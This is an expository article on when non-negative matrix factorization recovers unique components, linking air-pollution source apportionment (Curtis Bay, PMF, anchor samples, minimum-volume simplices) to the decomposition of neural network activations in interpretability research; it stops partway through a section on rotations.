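# Does the geometry that identifies air-pollution sources also identify components of neural network activations?

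## What do pollution monitoring and activation analysis have in common?

Source apportionment estimates how much of the pollution at a monitoring site comes from each kind of source, such as traffic, a smelter or sea spray. Instruments record only the total amount of each pollutant, so a carbon monoxide reading doesn't show how much came from cars. Analysts therefore use many readings of many pollutants to infer a short list of sources and their shares. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, has a problem of the same form. Researchers can read every number that a network computes on the way to its output, but a single number often mixes several unrelated things, and they want to split the mixture into parts that each mean something.

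Both fields often write their problem as the same equation and use matrix factorization to solve it. Air-pollution researchers can also use geometric theorems about when the solution is unique. Whether those theorems help with neural networks depends on how similar the two kinds of data are.

### The air matrix

Curtis Bay is a Baltimore neighbourhood next to an open-air coal export terminal, and its residents have reported dark dust in their homes for decades. In *Source apportionment of air pollution burden using geometric non-negative matrix factorization*, Jin, Salmerón and colleagues (2025) analysed 451,946 one-minute records from four sites there. Each record holds eight numbers: particle mass in four size ranges, black carbon (soot), carbon monoxide, nitric oxide and nitrogen dioxide. The records form a matrix $Y$ with $n = 451{,}946$ rows (samples) and $d = 8$ columns (channels).

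The model treats every sample as a sum of contributions from $K$ sources. The word "component" covers both air and networks, so call them $K$ components:

$$Y = WH, \qquad Y_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_{ik} H_{kj}$$

Row $k$ of $H$ is the profile of component $k$, the amount of each pollutant that comes with one unit of that component. The weight $W_{ik}$ is the amount of component $k$ in sample $i$. In Curtis Bay, with $K = 3$, one component accounts for over 70% of the fine and coarse particles. Another dominates carbon monoxide and accounts for about 70% of the soot and nitrogen oxides. The third appears only in the larger particles.

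The factorization does not supply names for the profiles, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns users of its factorization software that they have to interpret them themselves. Jin and colleagues interpreted theirs by comparing the weights with wind direction, bulldozer activity and daily traffic patterns, and linked two of the components to the coal terminal.

A source cannot physically contain a negative percentage of an element or emit negative mass (Hopke 2021, *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*), so every entry of $W$ and $H$ must be zero or more. With this constraint, the problem becomes non-negative matrix factorization (NMF).

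### The activation matrix

Most interpretability work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a long list of numbers, or vector, for each token from layer to layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a shared communication channel that each part of the network reads from and adds its output to. Attention modules move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks work on one token at a time. They expand the token's vector into a much longer one, apply a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and compress the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP neurons, and their values are the MLP activations.

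A layer's activation vector is whichever of these lists a researcher chooses to record for one token. Stacking the vectors from many tokens again gives a matrix $Y$, with tokens as samples and neurons as channels. In a vision network, the samples can be image patches.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, built such matrices from only 200 sentences, which a language model wrote about 20 concepts. They ran the sentences through three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small) and split the MLP activations into 100 to 400 components. A profile here is a pattern across neurons, and a weight is how strongly that pattern is present at a given token. They named each component by looking at the tokens where its weight was largest. One component in Llama had its largest weights on uses of the word "resonate", and another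 on phrases about implementing or establishing something.

| | Air monitoring | Activation analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sample (row of $Y$) | a minute, hour or day at a site | a token, or a patch of an image |
| Channel (column of $Y$) | a pollutant | a neuron, or one coordinate of the residual stream |
| Profile (row of $H$) | pollutants per unit of a source | a pattern across the channels |
| Weight (entry of $W$) | strength of the source at that time | strength of the pattern at that token |
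| Evidence used for naming | wind, traffic, activity at nearby sites | the tokens with the largest weights |

The most common tool for this job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applies to MLP layers, an encoder computes the weights in a single pass and sets any negative ones to zero. The weights are then multiplied by the dictionary to give the reconstruction. So an SAE is also an approximate factorization $Y \approx WH$, with non-negative weights $W$ and the dictionary as $H$. It differs from ordinary factorization in using a trained encoder to predict the weights and in how many components it allows.

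### Why the same data allow many answers

Take any invertible $K \times K$ matrix $Q$. Since $QQ^{-1}$ is the identity,

$$Y = WH = (WQ)(Q^{-1}H)$$

The weights $WQ$ and profiles $Q^{-1}H$ reproduce every entry of $Y$ exactly as well as $W$ and $H$ do. Infinitely many choices of $Q$ are possible, so a good fit is no reason to believe one set of profiles over another.

Hopke describes a site near a steel mill and a highway, in the days of leaded petrol, where the instruments measure lead, bromine and chromium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traffic has the profile (2, 1, 0) for those elements in that order, the mill has (0, 0, 1), and the weights of traffic and mill in three samples are (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). The instruments then read (6, 3, 1), (4, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 3). An analyst who sees only the readings could instead propose the profiles (6, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 3), with weights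 (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). These reproduce the readings exactly, and no profile or weight is negative. But the chromium-heavy component, which the analyst would naturally call the mill, now supplies 3 of the 12 units of lead, all of which came from traffic, and the readings don't rule out this mistake.

Non-negativity helps by ruling out every $Q$ that would make an entry negative, but as Hopke also notes, it generally doesn't rule out enough of them to identify the components. In the invented example, the ambiguity remains because traffic and the mill are both active in every sample. Conditions that remove the ambiguity, such as separability, require in one way or another that the samples come close enough to showing each component alone.

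Other constraints also narrow the choice. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) treats several familiar methods as one factorization under different constraints. Principal component analysis requires profiles to be at right angles to each other, k-means clustering assigns each sample to exactly one component, and NMF requires non-negative entries. A constraint that gives a single answer must also fit the true profiles. Principal component analysis normally returns one answer, but that answer is wrong if the true profiles are not at right angles.

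This is why the useful notion is identifiability, which is stricter than getting one output. Suppose that some true $W$ and $H$ generated the data. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, call the model identifiable if, under stated conditions on the true factors, any solution has the form

$$W_\star = W\Pi D, \qquad H_\star = D^{-1}\Pi^{\top}H$$

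where $\Pi$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the components, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix, which rescales them. These two freedoms never go away and rarely matter. It makes no difference which component comes first, or whether one unit of traffic means one car or a thousand. Fu and colleagues attach identifiability to a criterion for choosing the solution as well as to the model. The same data can have a recoverable answer under one criterion and not under another.

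Identifiability matters to interpretability researchers because if a different component would fit the data equally well, the fit is no evidence that the network contains the proposed one, and describing that component explains nothing about the network. In practice, the extracted components can be mixtures. Fu and colleagues show five topics that each of two methods extracted from 1,683 news articles. A standard topic model without a known identifiability guarantee spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics, while a method with a guarantee returned five clean topics, including a strike at General Motors and the basketball finals. Tidy word lists don't prove that the second method found the true topics, but the comparison illustrates the effect of an unwanted $Q$. SAEs have a related problem. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on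 the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the dictionary entries stay the same.

A component may still be useful even if it isn't unique. Shafran and colleagues amplify their components inside a running model and check whether the generated text moves towards the expected concept. A component that passes this test has a real effect, which may be enough for someone who only wants to steer the model. Passing is weaker evidence that the model itself uses that component, since a mixture of two true components could plausibly pass too.

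### Cones, extreme rays and simplices

The uniqueness theorems rely on a geometric picture in which each sample is an arrow from the origin, with one axis per channel. Because the weights are non-negative, every sample lies in the cone of the profiles, which is the set of all their combinations with non-negative weights. With one component the cone is a single ray, and with two it is a flat wedge. The cone's corner lines, called extreme rays, are the directions that no combination of its other directions can produce. Jin, Spada and colleagues (2025) explain in *Geometric Identification and Consistent Estimation of Source Apportionment* that if the samples cover the cone well enough, its extreme rays reveal the profiles up to scale. They apply the idea to daily measurements of 29 elements in the air over the Greenland ice sheet, where nobody has a reliable list of sources to start from.

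With three pollutants and three components, the geometry can be pictured in a room. One corner of the floor is the origin, and the three edges that meet there are the axes, one for each pollutant. The three profiles are arrows pointing from that corner into the room. The cone is the three-sided funnel they span, with its tip in the corner and no far end, and every sample is an arrow inside it. Dividing each sample by the sum of its three readings removes the overall amount of pollution and keeps only the mix. This moves every arrowhead onto one tilted plane, where the cone becomes a triangle with a profile at each corner and the samples become dots inside it.

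The triangle is a simplex, the simplest shape with a given number of corners. A simplex with two corners is a line segment, and one with four is a tetrahedron. Finding the profiles means finding the triangle's corners from the dots inside it. In a simulated example by Jin, Salmerón and colleagues, the corners estimated from 80 dots fall visibly short of the true ones, and those estimated from 1,000 dots are much closer.

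The freedom to choose $Q$ is visible here too. Any triangle that encloses all the dots and stays within the non-negative part of the sheet gives a valid non-negative factorization. The largest such triangle has a pure pollutant at each corner, which means setting $H$ to the identity and $W$ to $Y$. This factorization always fits perfectly, but it is uninformative because it treats each pollutant as its own source. The equivalent for a network is one component per neuron. In Hopke's plot of iron against silicon for simulated mixtures of soil and basalt, the dots fill a wedge between the two axes. The true profiles lie somewhere between the edges of that wedge and the axes, but locating them exactly requires more information.

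### Three apparent mismatches

Sign is the most obvious difference. Concentrations cannot be negative, so when the soot sensor in Curtis Bay gave negative readings in 45,039 records, Jin, Salmerón and colleagues could shift that channel upwards. MLP activations often take both signs, and Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing them into non-negative numbers may distort their structure. In the residual stream, the signs also depend on the choice of coordinates. No operation there singles out particular axes, so researchers can rotate the coordinates without changing the relevant computation, and a rotation can make positive entries negative. Shafran and colleagues therefore use semi-NMF, which keeps the weights non-negative but lets profiles have any sign. The data can still be described by a cone, but non-negativity no longer limits how far the triangle formed by the profiles can spread.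 Dividing by the sum also becomes unsafe, because the sum can be zero or negative.

Density is harder to judge. Pollution comes in bursts. In Curtis Bay, the readings for the largest particles are mostly zero below their 85th percentile. Activation vectors are typically dense, and the sparsity in an SAE is in the weights. Barez and colleagues point out that a small number of active components can still produce a vector with no zeros. Density in $Y$ therefore does not by itself rule out the geometry, which depends on zeros, or near-zeros, in $W$ or $H$. Nobody observes those directly, and some of the zeros in published factorizations come from the method. For their two bigger models, for instance, Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest 1% of entries in each profile and set the rest to zero.

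The number of components may be the most serious mismatch. With three components and eight channels, the data lie in a three-dimensional subspace of the eight-dimensional space. Many interpretability researchers suspect that networks pack more components into a layer than it has dimensions, which they call superposition, and they usually give an SAE several times as many dictionary entries as the layer has dimensions. Each sample then gives $d$ equations for more than $d$ unknown weights, so knowing $H$ exactly is generally not enough to solve for $W$ without a further assumption such as sparsity. But the size of the dictionary is a poor guide to the true number of components. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes MLP dictionaries with twice as many entries as neurons, in which fewer than half of the entries might be active enough to interpret.

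## When does a non-negative factorization have a unique answer?

A generic non-negative matrix has many exact factorizations, according to *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025). Uniqueness theorems therefore add assumptions about the true $W$ and $H$, and nearly all of these concern which entries are zero. The best-known assumption is that every component appears alone somewhere in the data. Weaker assumptions require only that each component is absent often enough.

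Below, $\mathrm{cone}(M)$ means the cone generated by the rows of a matrix $M$. Unless stated otherwise, the data contain no noise and the $K$ profiles are linearly independent, so $H$ has rank $K$.

### Anchor samples and anchor channels

Separability comes in two forms. The weights $W$ are separable if every component $k$ has an anchor sample, a row $i_k$ in which only component $k$ has a non-zero weight:

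$$W_{i_k k} > 0, \qquad W_{i_k l} = 0 \ \text{ for all } l \neq k$$

The readings in that sample then equal the profile, up to scale. Remote-sensing analysts have relied on this for decades. A hyperspectral camera records a whole spectrum at each pixel, and a pixel usually mixes several materials, such as soil, water and grass. Analysts assume that each material also has a "pure pixel" that contains nothing else. *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF* (Pan, Leplat and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent from audio, where each instrument or speaker in a recording is at some moment the only one making a sound.

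The profiles $H$ are separable if every component $k$ has an anchor channel, a column $j_k$ with $H_{k j_k} > 0$ and $H_{l j_k} = 0$ for all $l \neq k$. Column $j_k$ of the data is then proportional to the weights of component $k$, so it shows when the component was active and how strongly. In topic models, where samples are documents and channels are words, an anchor channel is an anchor word. The word occurs in only one topic, so its count in a document measures how much of that topic the document contains.

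Mathematically, the second form is the first applied to the transposed matrix, so every theorem about one has a counterpart for the other. But in practice, an anchor sample requires a time when every other source is off or downwind, while an anchor channel requires a pollutant that no other source emits. In the steel-mill example, lead was an anchor channel for traffic and chromium was one for the mill, but neither component had an anchor sample.

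### Why anchor samples fix the profiles

*Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables by Tri-Factorizing Their Non-negative Regression Coefficient* (2026) includes a short version of the proof. Suppose that $Y = WH$, every component has an anchor sample, and $H$ has rank $K$.

1. Every sample lies in the cone of the profiles, so $\mathrm{cone}(Y) \subseteq \mathrm{cone}(H)$.
2. Every profile is an anchor sample divided by a positive number. So every profile lies in the cone of the data, and $\mathrm{cone}(H) \subseteq \mathrm{cone}(Y)$. The two cones are equal.
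3. The extreme rays of this cone are the profiles. To see this, split profile $h_k$ into two vectors of the cone, $h_k = u + v$, with $u = \sum_l a_l h_l$ and $v = \sum_l b_l h_l$ and all coefficients non-negative. Linear independence forces $a_l + b_l = 0$ for every $l \neq k$, and two non-negative numbers that add up to zero are both zero. So $u$ and $v$ are multiples of $h_k$, which makes $h_k$ an extreme ray. A vector that mixes two or more profiles does split into parts with different directions, so the cone has no other extreme rays.
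4. Now take a rival factorization $Y = W'H'$, also with $K$ components and with its own anchor samples. The same argument gives $\mathrm{cone}(H') = \mathrm{cone}(Y)$. Any set of vectors that generates a cone must include a vector along each extreme ray, because nothing else in the cone can produce it. There are $K$ extreme rays and $K$ rows in $H'$, so the rows of $H'$ are the original profiles, up to order and scale.
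5. Linearly independent profiles allow only one set of weights for each sample, namely $W = YH^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{-1}$. So the weights are unique too.

This argument holds whatever the signs of the entries of $H$. Recovering the profiles also doesn't require them to be linearly independent. Pan and colleagues require only that no profile lies in the cone of the others, since such a profile would be indistinguishable from an ordinary mixed sample. But if the profiles are linearly dependent, the weights are generally not unique.

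### Separability as a selection rule

The proof compares the true factorization only with others that also have anchor samples. Factorizations without anchor samples may still fit the data. For example, suppose two components have the profiles (3, 1) and (1, 3) over two pollutants, and an instrument takes three samples.

| Reading | Weights on (3, 1) and (1, 3) | Weights on (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
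| (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |
| (1, 3) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |

Both factorizations are exact and non-negative, and so are many in between, such as the one with profiles (5, 1) and (1, 5). Only the factorization with profiles (3, 1) and (1, 3) has anchor samples. Assuming separability therefore selects one factorization from the many that fit, the one with the narrowest possible cone. That factorization is correct if each real component appeared alone in some sample.

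With two components, the data can't be used to rule out the assumption that each component has a pure sample. The data form a flat wedge with a sample on each of its two edges, so an analyst who looks for two anchor samples will find them whether or not they are pure. With three or more components, a partial check is possible. If the cone of the data has more than $K$ extreme rays, no $K$-component factorization with anchor samples fits exactly.

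It is easy to work out what happens when the assumption is wrong. Scale the two true profiles to sum to one, which gives (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and suppose that the purest samples are only 80% pure. The sample nearest to the first profile is then

$$0.8 \times (0.75,\ 0.25) + 0.2 \times (0.25,\ 0.75) = (0.65,\ 0.35)$$

The analyst takes this for the first profile and, by symmetry, takes (0.35, 0.65) for the second. The fit is still perfect, so the residuals don't reveal the mistake. The weights are also wrong. If the true share of the first component in a sample is $s$, the estimated share is $(s - 0.2)/0.6$, so a share of 65% is estimated as 75%. The estimated profiles are too similar, and the samples look purer than they are.

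### When non-negativity alone is enough

If both factors have anchors, an analyst no longer needs a selection rule, because no rival non-negative factorization with $K$ components exists at all. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) shows that this case is visible in the data before anyone fits a model. Anchors on both sides exist exactly when some $K$ rows $i_1, \dots, i_K$ and $K$ columns $j_1, \dots, j_K$ of $Y$ form a diagonal pattern:

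$$Y_{i_k j_k} > 0, \qquad Y_{i_k j_l} = 0 \ \text{ for all } l \neq k$$

The contribution of component $k$ to the data set is then column $j_k$ times row $i_k$, divided by the entry where they cross. In the steel-mill example, the lead and chromium columns would have this pattern if the data included one sample from a day when the mill is shut, (2, 1, 0), and one from a night with no traffic, (0, 0, 1). Traffic's part of any sample is then that sample's lead reading times (2, 1, 0)/2. For the mixed sample (4, 2, 2), this gives (4, 2, 0), which is correct.

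A factorization with two components is unique if and only if there are anchors on both sides, as *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) explains. The original steel-mill data had anchor channels but no anchor samples, which is why its factorization was ambiguous.

For larger $K$, a factorization can be unique only if no profile is non-zero in every channel where another profile is non-zero, and the same holds for the columns of weights. Suppose that profile $h_1$ is positive wherever $h_2$ is. Then, for a small enough $\varepsilon > 0$, the vector $h_1 - \varepsilon h_2$ is still non-negative. An analyst can replace $h_1$ with this vector and add $\varepsilon$ times the weights of component 1 to those of component 2, which leaves the product unchanged. In a unique factorization, every component must therefore be absent from at least one channel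 and at least one sample. This is a demanding requirement for air pollution, since many sources emit at least a trace of most chemical species.

One zero per profile isn't enough to make the factorization unique. Gillis (2012), in *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing*, points out that any 3-by-3 matrix $M$ equals both $MI$ and $IM$, where $I$ is the identity. So if three samples are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the profiles can be either the samples themselves or the individual pollutants, and both factorizations are exact.

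David Donoho and Victoria Stodden published an early uniqueness theorem in 2004, for data in which no component ever needs to appear alone. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, restate its three conditions:

- **Generative model.** The components form $P$ parts with $A$ alternative versions each, so $K = AP$. Pictures of a jointed figure fit this description if each limb is a part and each position of the limb is a version.
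- **Complete factorial sampling.** Every combination of one version per part occurs in some sample, with zero weight on all other components.
- **Separability.** Every version of every part has an anchor channel, such as a pixel that only this limb in this position covers.

Pan and Doshi-Velez also correct the theorem by requiring more than two versions of each part. With two parts and two versions, the samples can be (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1). These meet all three conditions, but an analyst could just as well take the four samples themselves as the profiles. The corrected sampling condition still requires many samples. For example, a figure with four limbs and four positions per limb requires $4^4 = 256$ different pictures. Air sources have no obvious equivalent of limbs and positions, so the theorem suits images better than pollution data.

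### Sufficiently scattered weights

The sufficiently scattered condition removes the need for pure samples in a more general way. It has two parts. The main one is

$$\mathcal{C} = \left\{x \in \mathbb{R}^K_+ : \ \textstyle\sum_k x_k \ge \sqrt{K-1}\,\|x\|_2 \right\} \subseteq \mathrm{cone}(W)$$

where $\|x\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the weight vector $x$. The ratio of the sum to the length measures how even a mixture is. It equals 1 for a pure sample and $\sqrt{K}$ for equal parts of everything. So the condition says that every mixture above a certain evenness must lie within the cone of the weights that actually occur. The second part is a technicality that rules out borderline cases: no rotated or reflected copy of the non-negative region may contain all the weights, apart from copies that only reorder the axes.

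For three components, the condition can be drawn in a triangle. Scaling each row of $W$ to sum to one turns the samples into dots in a triangle with a pure component at each corner. The weights are sufficiently scattered if a rubber band around the dots encloses the circle that just touches all three sides, with a little room to spare near the corners. Since the circle touches every side, some dots must lie on every side, and a dot on a side is a sample from which one component is missing. The condition therefore requires samples with one component absent, rather than samples with only one component present. For general $K$, every component must be absent from at least $K-1$ samples (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025, *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*).

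Under this condition, some data sets with no anchor samples still have a unique factorization. Suppose there are three components and the purest samples have weights (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the five other orderings of these numbers. No component appears alone, but the six dots form a hexagon that comfortably encloses the circle. With two components, the triangle shrinks to a line segment and the condition is the same as separability, which is why 80% purity was not enough for a unique answer in the two-component example.

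Huang and colleagues proved the main result for plain NMF in 2014, as Fu and colleagues describe. If $W$ and $H$ are both sufficiently scattered, every exact non-negative factorization with $K$ components is the true one, up to order and scale. This condition is not necessary. Gillis and Rajkó give a 4-by-4 matrix of rank three whose factorization is unique even though neither factor is sufficiently scattered.

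Checking the condition is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large $K$. Fu and colleagues tested it approximately on random weight matrices with 500 rows and zeros in random places. As the number of zeros grew, the matrices switched sharply from almost always failing to almost always passing. In such random matrices, $K-1$ zeros per component are nearly always enough. However, zeros in real weights are rarely independent. If the same wind brings smoke from two neighbouring plants, many of their zeros may fall in the same samples and do little to help satisfy the condition.

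### The smallest simplex around the data

The theorem for plain NMF still requires zeros in the profiles. Fu and colleagues point out that this fails in remote sensing, where many materials reflect some light at every wavelength. The remedy goes back to a 1994 proposal by the remote-sensing researcher Maurice Craig: of all the simplices that enclose the data, choose the one with the smallest volume. If the dots spread widely enough inside the true triangle, any other triangle around them has to be larger. In symbols, the analyst solves

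$$\min_{W,\,H} \ \det(HH^{\top}) \quad \text{such that} \quad Y = WH,\quad W \ge 0,\quad \textstyle\sum_k W_{ik} = 1 \text{ for every sample } i$$

where the determinant stands in for the volume. Craig's idea remained a conjecture until 2015, when two groups proved that it recovers the true factors if $W$ is sufficiently scattered and both factors have rank $K$. The profiles need no zeros, and they may even contain negative entries.

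The hexagon shows where the condition comes from. The true triangle encloses the six dots, but so does an upside-down triangle whose sides lie along the hexagon's other three edges. If the purest samples have purity $c$, the upside-down triangle's sides are $3c - 1$ times as long as the true triangle's. At 80% purity they are 1.4 times as long, so minimum volume selects the true triangle. At a purity of two thirds, the triangles are the same size and the answer is ambiguous. Below two thirds, the upside-down triangle is smaller, so minimum volume selects a wrong answer that fits the data perfectly.

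Requiring each sample's weights to sum to one is restrictive, because pollution levels rise and fall. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) describes two alternatives under which the theorem still holds: scaling each component's weights to sum to one over all samples, or scaling each profile to sum to one. The first loses no generality, because the scale of a component is arbitrary. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) instead maximizes $\det(W^{\top}W)$, the spread of the weights. For exact data this is the same problem as minimizing $\det(HH^{\top})$, because replacing $W$ by $WQ$ and $H$ by $Q^{-1}H$ multiplies the first determinant by $\det(Q)^2$ and divides the second by it.

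### When only some components are unique

An analyst may care about one source more than the rest, and a single profile can be unique even when the full factorization isn't. Chemists have long used this idea to identify individual compounds in a reaction, and Gillis and Rajkó turned it into a theorem. Profile $k$ is unique under two conditions:

- Component $k$ has an anchor sample.
- In the channels where profile $k$ is zero, the other $K-1$ profiles are linearly independent.

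The proof uses the fact that non-negative numbers can't cancel. The anchor sample is zero in every channel where profile $k$ is zero, so another factorization can reproduce this sample only with profiles that are also zero in all those channels. But the data in those channels have rank $K-1$, so at least $K-1$ of its $K$ profiles must be non-zero there. That leaves at most one profile for the anchor sample, and it must match the sample up to scale.

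Gillis and Rajkó illustrate the theorem with three profiles over five channels: (2, 1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 2, 2). Each component has an anchor sample. The first profile is unique because it is zero in the last two channels, where the other two profiles, (2, 1) and (2, 2), are linearly independent. Without the fifth channel, this guarantee no longer holds. The profiles (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) then reproduce the same data, and the sample that appeared to contain only the first component is the sum of the first two of these new profiles. A single channel can therefore determine whether a component is identifiable. Gillis and Rajkó also show how to apply such results in sequence, using a profile already known to be unique to help determine whether the next one is.

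### Finding the corners

Finding a minimum-volume simplex is NP-hard in general, but anchor samples make the problem easy. The most widely used method is the successive projection algorithm. Fu and colleagues describe it as follows, in the notation used here:

1. Divide each sample by the sum of its readings, so that all samples lie in the simplex of the scaled profiles.
2. Select the sample with the greatest length.
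3. From every sample, subtract the part that points in the direction of the selected one.
4. Select the longest of the remaining vectors, subtract again, and repeat until there are $K$ selected samples. In their original form, these are the profiles.
5. Compute the weights by non-negative least squares, which finds the non-negative combination of profiles closest to each sample.

The selection works because a weighted average that mixes different vectors is shorter than the longest of them, so the longest sample must be a corner. Subtraction reduces that corner to zero, so the algorithm can't choose it twice.

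When the two pure samples are added to the steel-mill data and every sample is scaled, the mill sample is (0, 0, 1), with length 1, and the traffic sample is (0.67, 0.33, 0), with length 0.75. Every mixed sample is shorter than 0.7. The algorithm selects the mill sample first, and the subtraction removes the chromium reading from every sample. The traffic sample is now the longest, so the algorithm selects it next, and both profiles are correct. Without the two pure samples, the algorithm selects (6, 3, 1) and then (2, 1, 3), the mistaken profiles from the earlier example. The algorithm always returns $K$ samples and gives no warning if they are mixtures.

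*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization through Cone Collapse*, by Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), describes an algorithm that finds the corners of the data by shrinking a cone around them. The cone starts with one ray along each axis, so that it contains all the data, and the algorithm tilts the rays step by step towards the average sample. If a sample falls outside the shrinking cone, the algorithm adds it as a new ray, and it removes any ray that is a non-negative combination of the others. On clean data, it stops after finitely many steps with all the extreme rays of the data. Unlike successive projection, it doesn't require their number in advance, so it could show that the data have more corners than the analyst's $K$.

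### What noise does

A matrix with a unique exact factorization can lose that property under a small perturbation, as *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* notes. Measurement error turns zeros into small positive numbers, so the theorems above no longer apply as stated. For real data, it is more useful to ask how far a small amount of noise can move the estimated profiles.

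For separable data, Pan and colleagues quote an explicit threshold. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total error in any scaled sample, adding up the absolute errors over channels. An earlier convex method selects the correct anchor samples, and so finds each profile to within $\epsilon$, if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\kappa\,(1-\beta)}{20}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the smallest distance between any profile and the cone of the others, and $\beta$ is the largest share that one component has in any sample other than the anchors. For the scaled profiles (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), $\kappa$ is 2/3. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the threshold is about 0.007, so the total error in a sample must stay below 0.7% of its total reading. The guarantee therefore allows little noise even in an easy case, but it is a worst-case guarantee, and the method may well work with more.

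Selecting a single sample per corner also wastes information, because real data often contain several nearly pure samples of a component, each with its own error. Pan and colleagues assume such groups exist and take the average or median of each, which reduces the effect of noise and outliers. They determine the size of each group from the data.

Minimum volume had no comparable guarantee until Barbarino and colleagues supplied one. The sufficiently scattered condition by itself isn't enough: for any level of noise, however small, there are data for which the smallest simplex is far from the true one. They therefore use a stricter version, which replaces $\sqrt{K-1}$ in the formula for $\mathcal{C}$ with a smaller number $p$. In the triangle picture, a smaller $p$ means a larger circle, and the dots must enclose whatever part of it lies inside the triangle. At $p = 1$ the circle passes through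 the corners, and the condition becomes separability. Writing $q = \sqrt{K - p^2}$, the theorem tolerates noise up to

$$\varepsilon \le C\,\frac{\sigma_K(H)}{K^{9/2}}\,\frac{q^2}{p^2}\left(\min\{q, \sqrt{2}\} - 1\right)^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any sample, measured as an ordinary distance, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The smallest singular value of $H$, $\sigma_K(H)$, measures how far the profiles are from being linearly dependent, and is close to zero if two sources have nearly the same profile. As $p$ approaches $\sqrt{K-1}$, $q$ approaches 1 and the tolerance disappears.

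Within this limit, the bound on the error in the profiles grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so halving the bound requires cutting the noise to a quarter. For separable data, a second theorem gives a bound proportional to $\varepsilon$. Nearly pure samples therefore let the method tolerate more noise and produce a more accurate result.

Barbarino and colleagues also compare minimum volume with algorithms designed for the separable case. The error bound for successive projection grows with the square of the condition number of $H$, which is large when profiles resemble each other. If the data are first rescaled to make the profiles more distinct, the bound grows only in proportion to the condition number. The bound for minimum volume does too, but with an extra factor of $K^{3/2}$. Successive projection is also greedy, so a wrong early choice distorts every later subtraction.

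The dependence on $K$ is worrying for large factorizations. Going from 3 components to 100 raises $K^{9/2}$ from about 140 to a billion, and the guaranteed noise tolerance shrinks accordingly, even if the profiles are equally distinct. Barbarino and colleagues don't know whether their bounds are tight, so minimum volume may tolerate far more noise than the bounds guarantee.

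## How is uniqueness obtained in air-pollution studies?

Most air-pollution studies don't rely on separability. Their standard tool is positive matrix factorization (PMF), which *Toolbox for accurate estimation and validation of Positive Matrix Factorization solutions* (2025) describes as the most commonly used approach for particle pollution. PMF neither assumes nor searches for anchor samples. It returns one of the many non-negative factorizations that fit the data, and the analyst uses outside knowledge to accept it or steer PMF towards another. Two less common methods, Unmix and GeomNMF, infer the profiles from the shape of the data cloud. Of the three methods, only GeomNMF assumes a form of separability.

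### Weighted least squares in PMF

PMF minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors. Its users call this sum $Q$, but that letter already stands for a matrix here, so call it $L$:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{Y_{ij}-\sum_{k} W_{ik}H_{kj}}{s_{ij}}\right)^2$$

The number $s_{ij}$ is the analyst's estimate of the uncertainty in reading $Y_{ij}$. A model error of 2 units adds 4 to $L$ when the reading's uncertainty is 1 unit, but only 0.04 when it is 10. Analysts can therefore keep unreliable readings without letting them dominate the fit. For a missing reading, Hopke describes filling in the pollutant's geometric mean and setting the uncertainty to four times that mean.

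The fitting algorithm starts from random profiles and improves them step by step, so it can get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Norris, Duvall and colleagues (2014), in *EPA Positive Matrix Factorization (PMF) 5.0 Fundamentals and User Guide*, therefore recommend 100 runs from different starting points for a final result. By default, the software keeps the run with the best fit. Repeated runs make a poor fit less likely, but they don't make the answer unique, because quite different profiles can give the same $L$.

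### Rotations, Fpeak and constraints

Air-pollution researchers call this freedom rotational ambiguity, and they call any allowed switch from $W$ and $H$ to $WQ$ and $Q^{-1}H$ a rotation. Paatero, Hopke and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models*, break rotations down into elementary steps that involve two components at a time. Write $w_k$ for column $k$ of the weights and $h_k$ for profile $k$. For components $a$ and $b$ and a number $r$, the step is

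$$w_a \to w_a + r\,w_b, \qquad h_b \to h_b - r\,h_a$$

The two changes cancel, so the product $WH$ stays the same. If $r$ is positive, weights can only rise and profile entries can only fall. If $r$ is negative, the reverse happens. Either way, the step must stop when an entry reaches zero.

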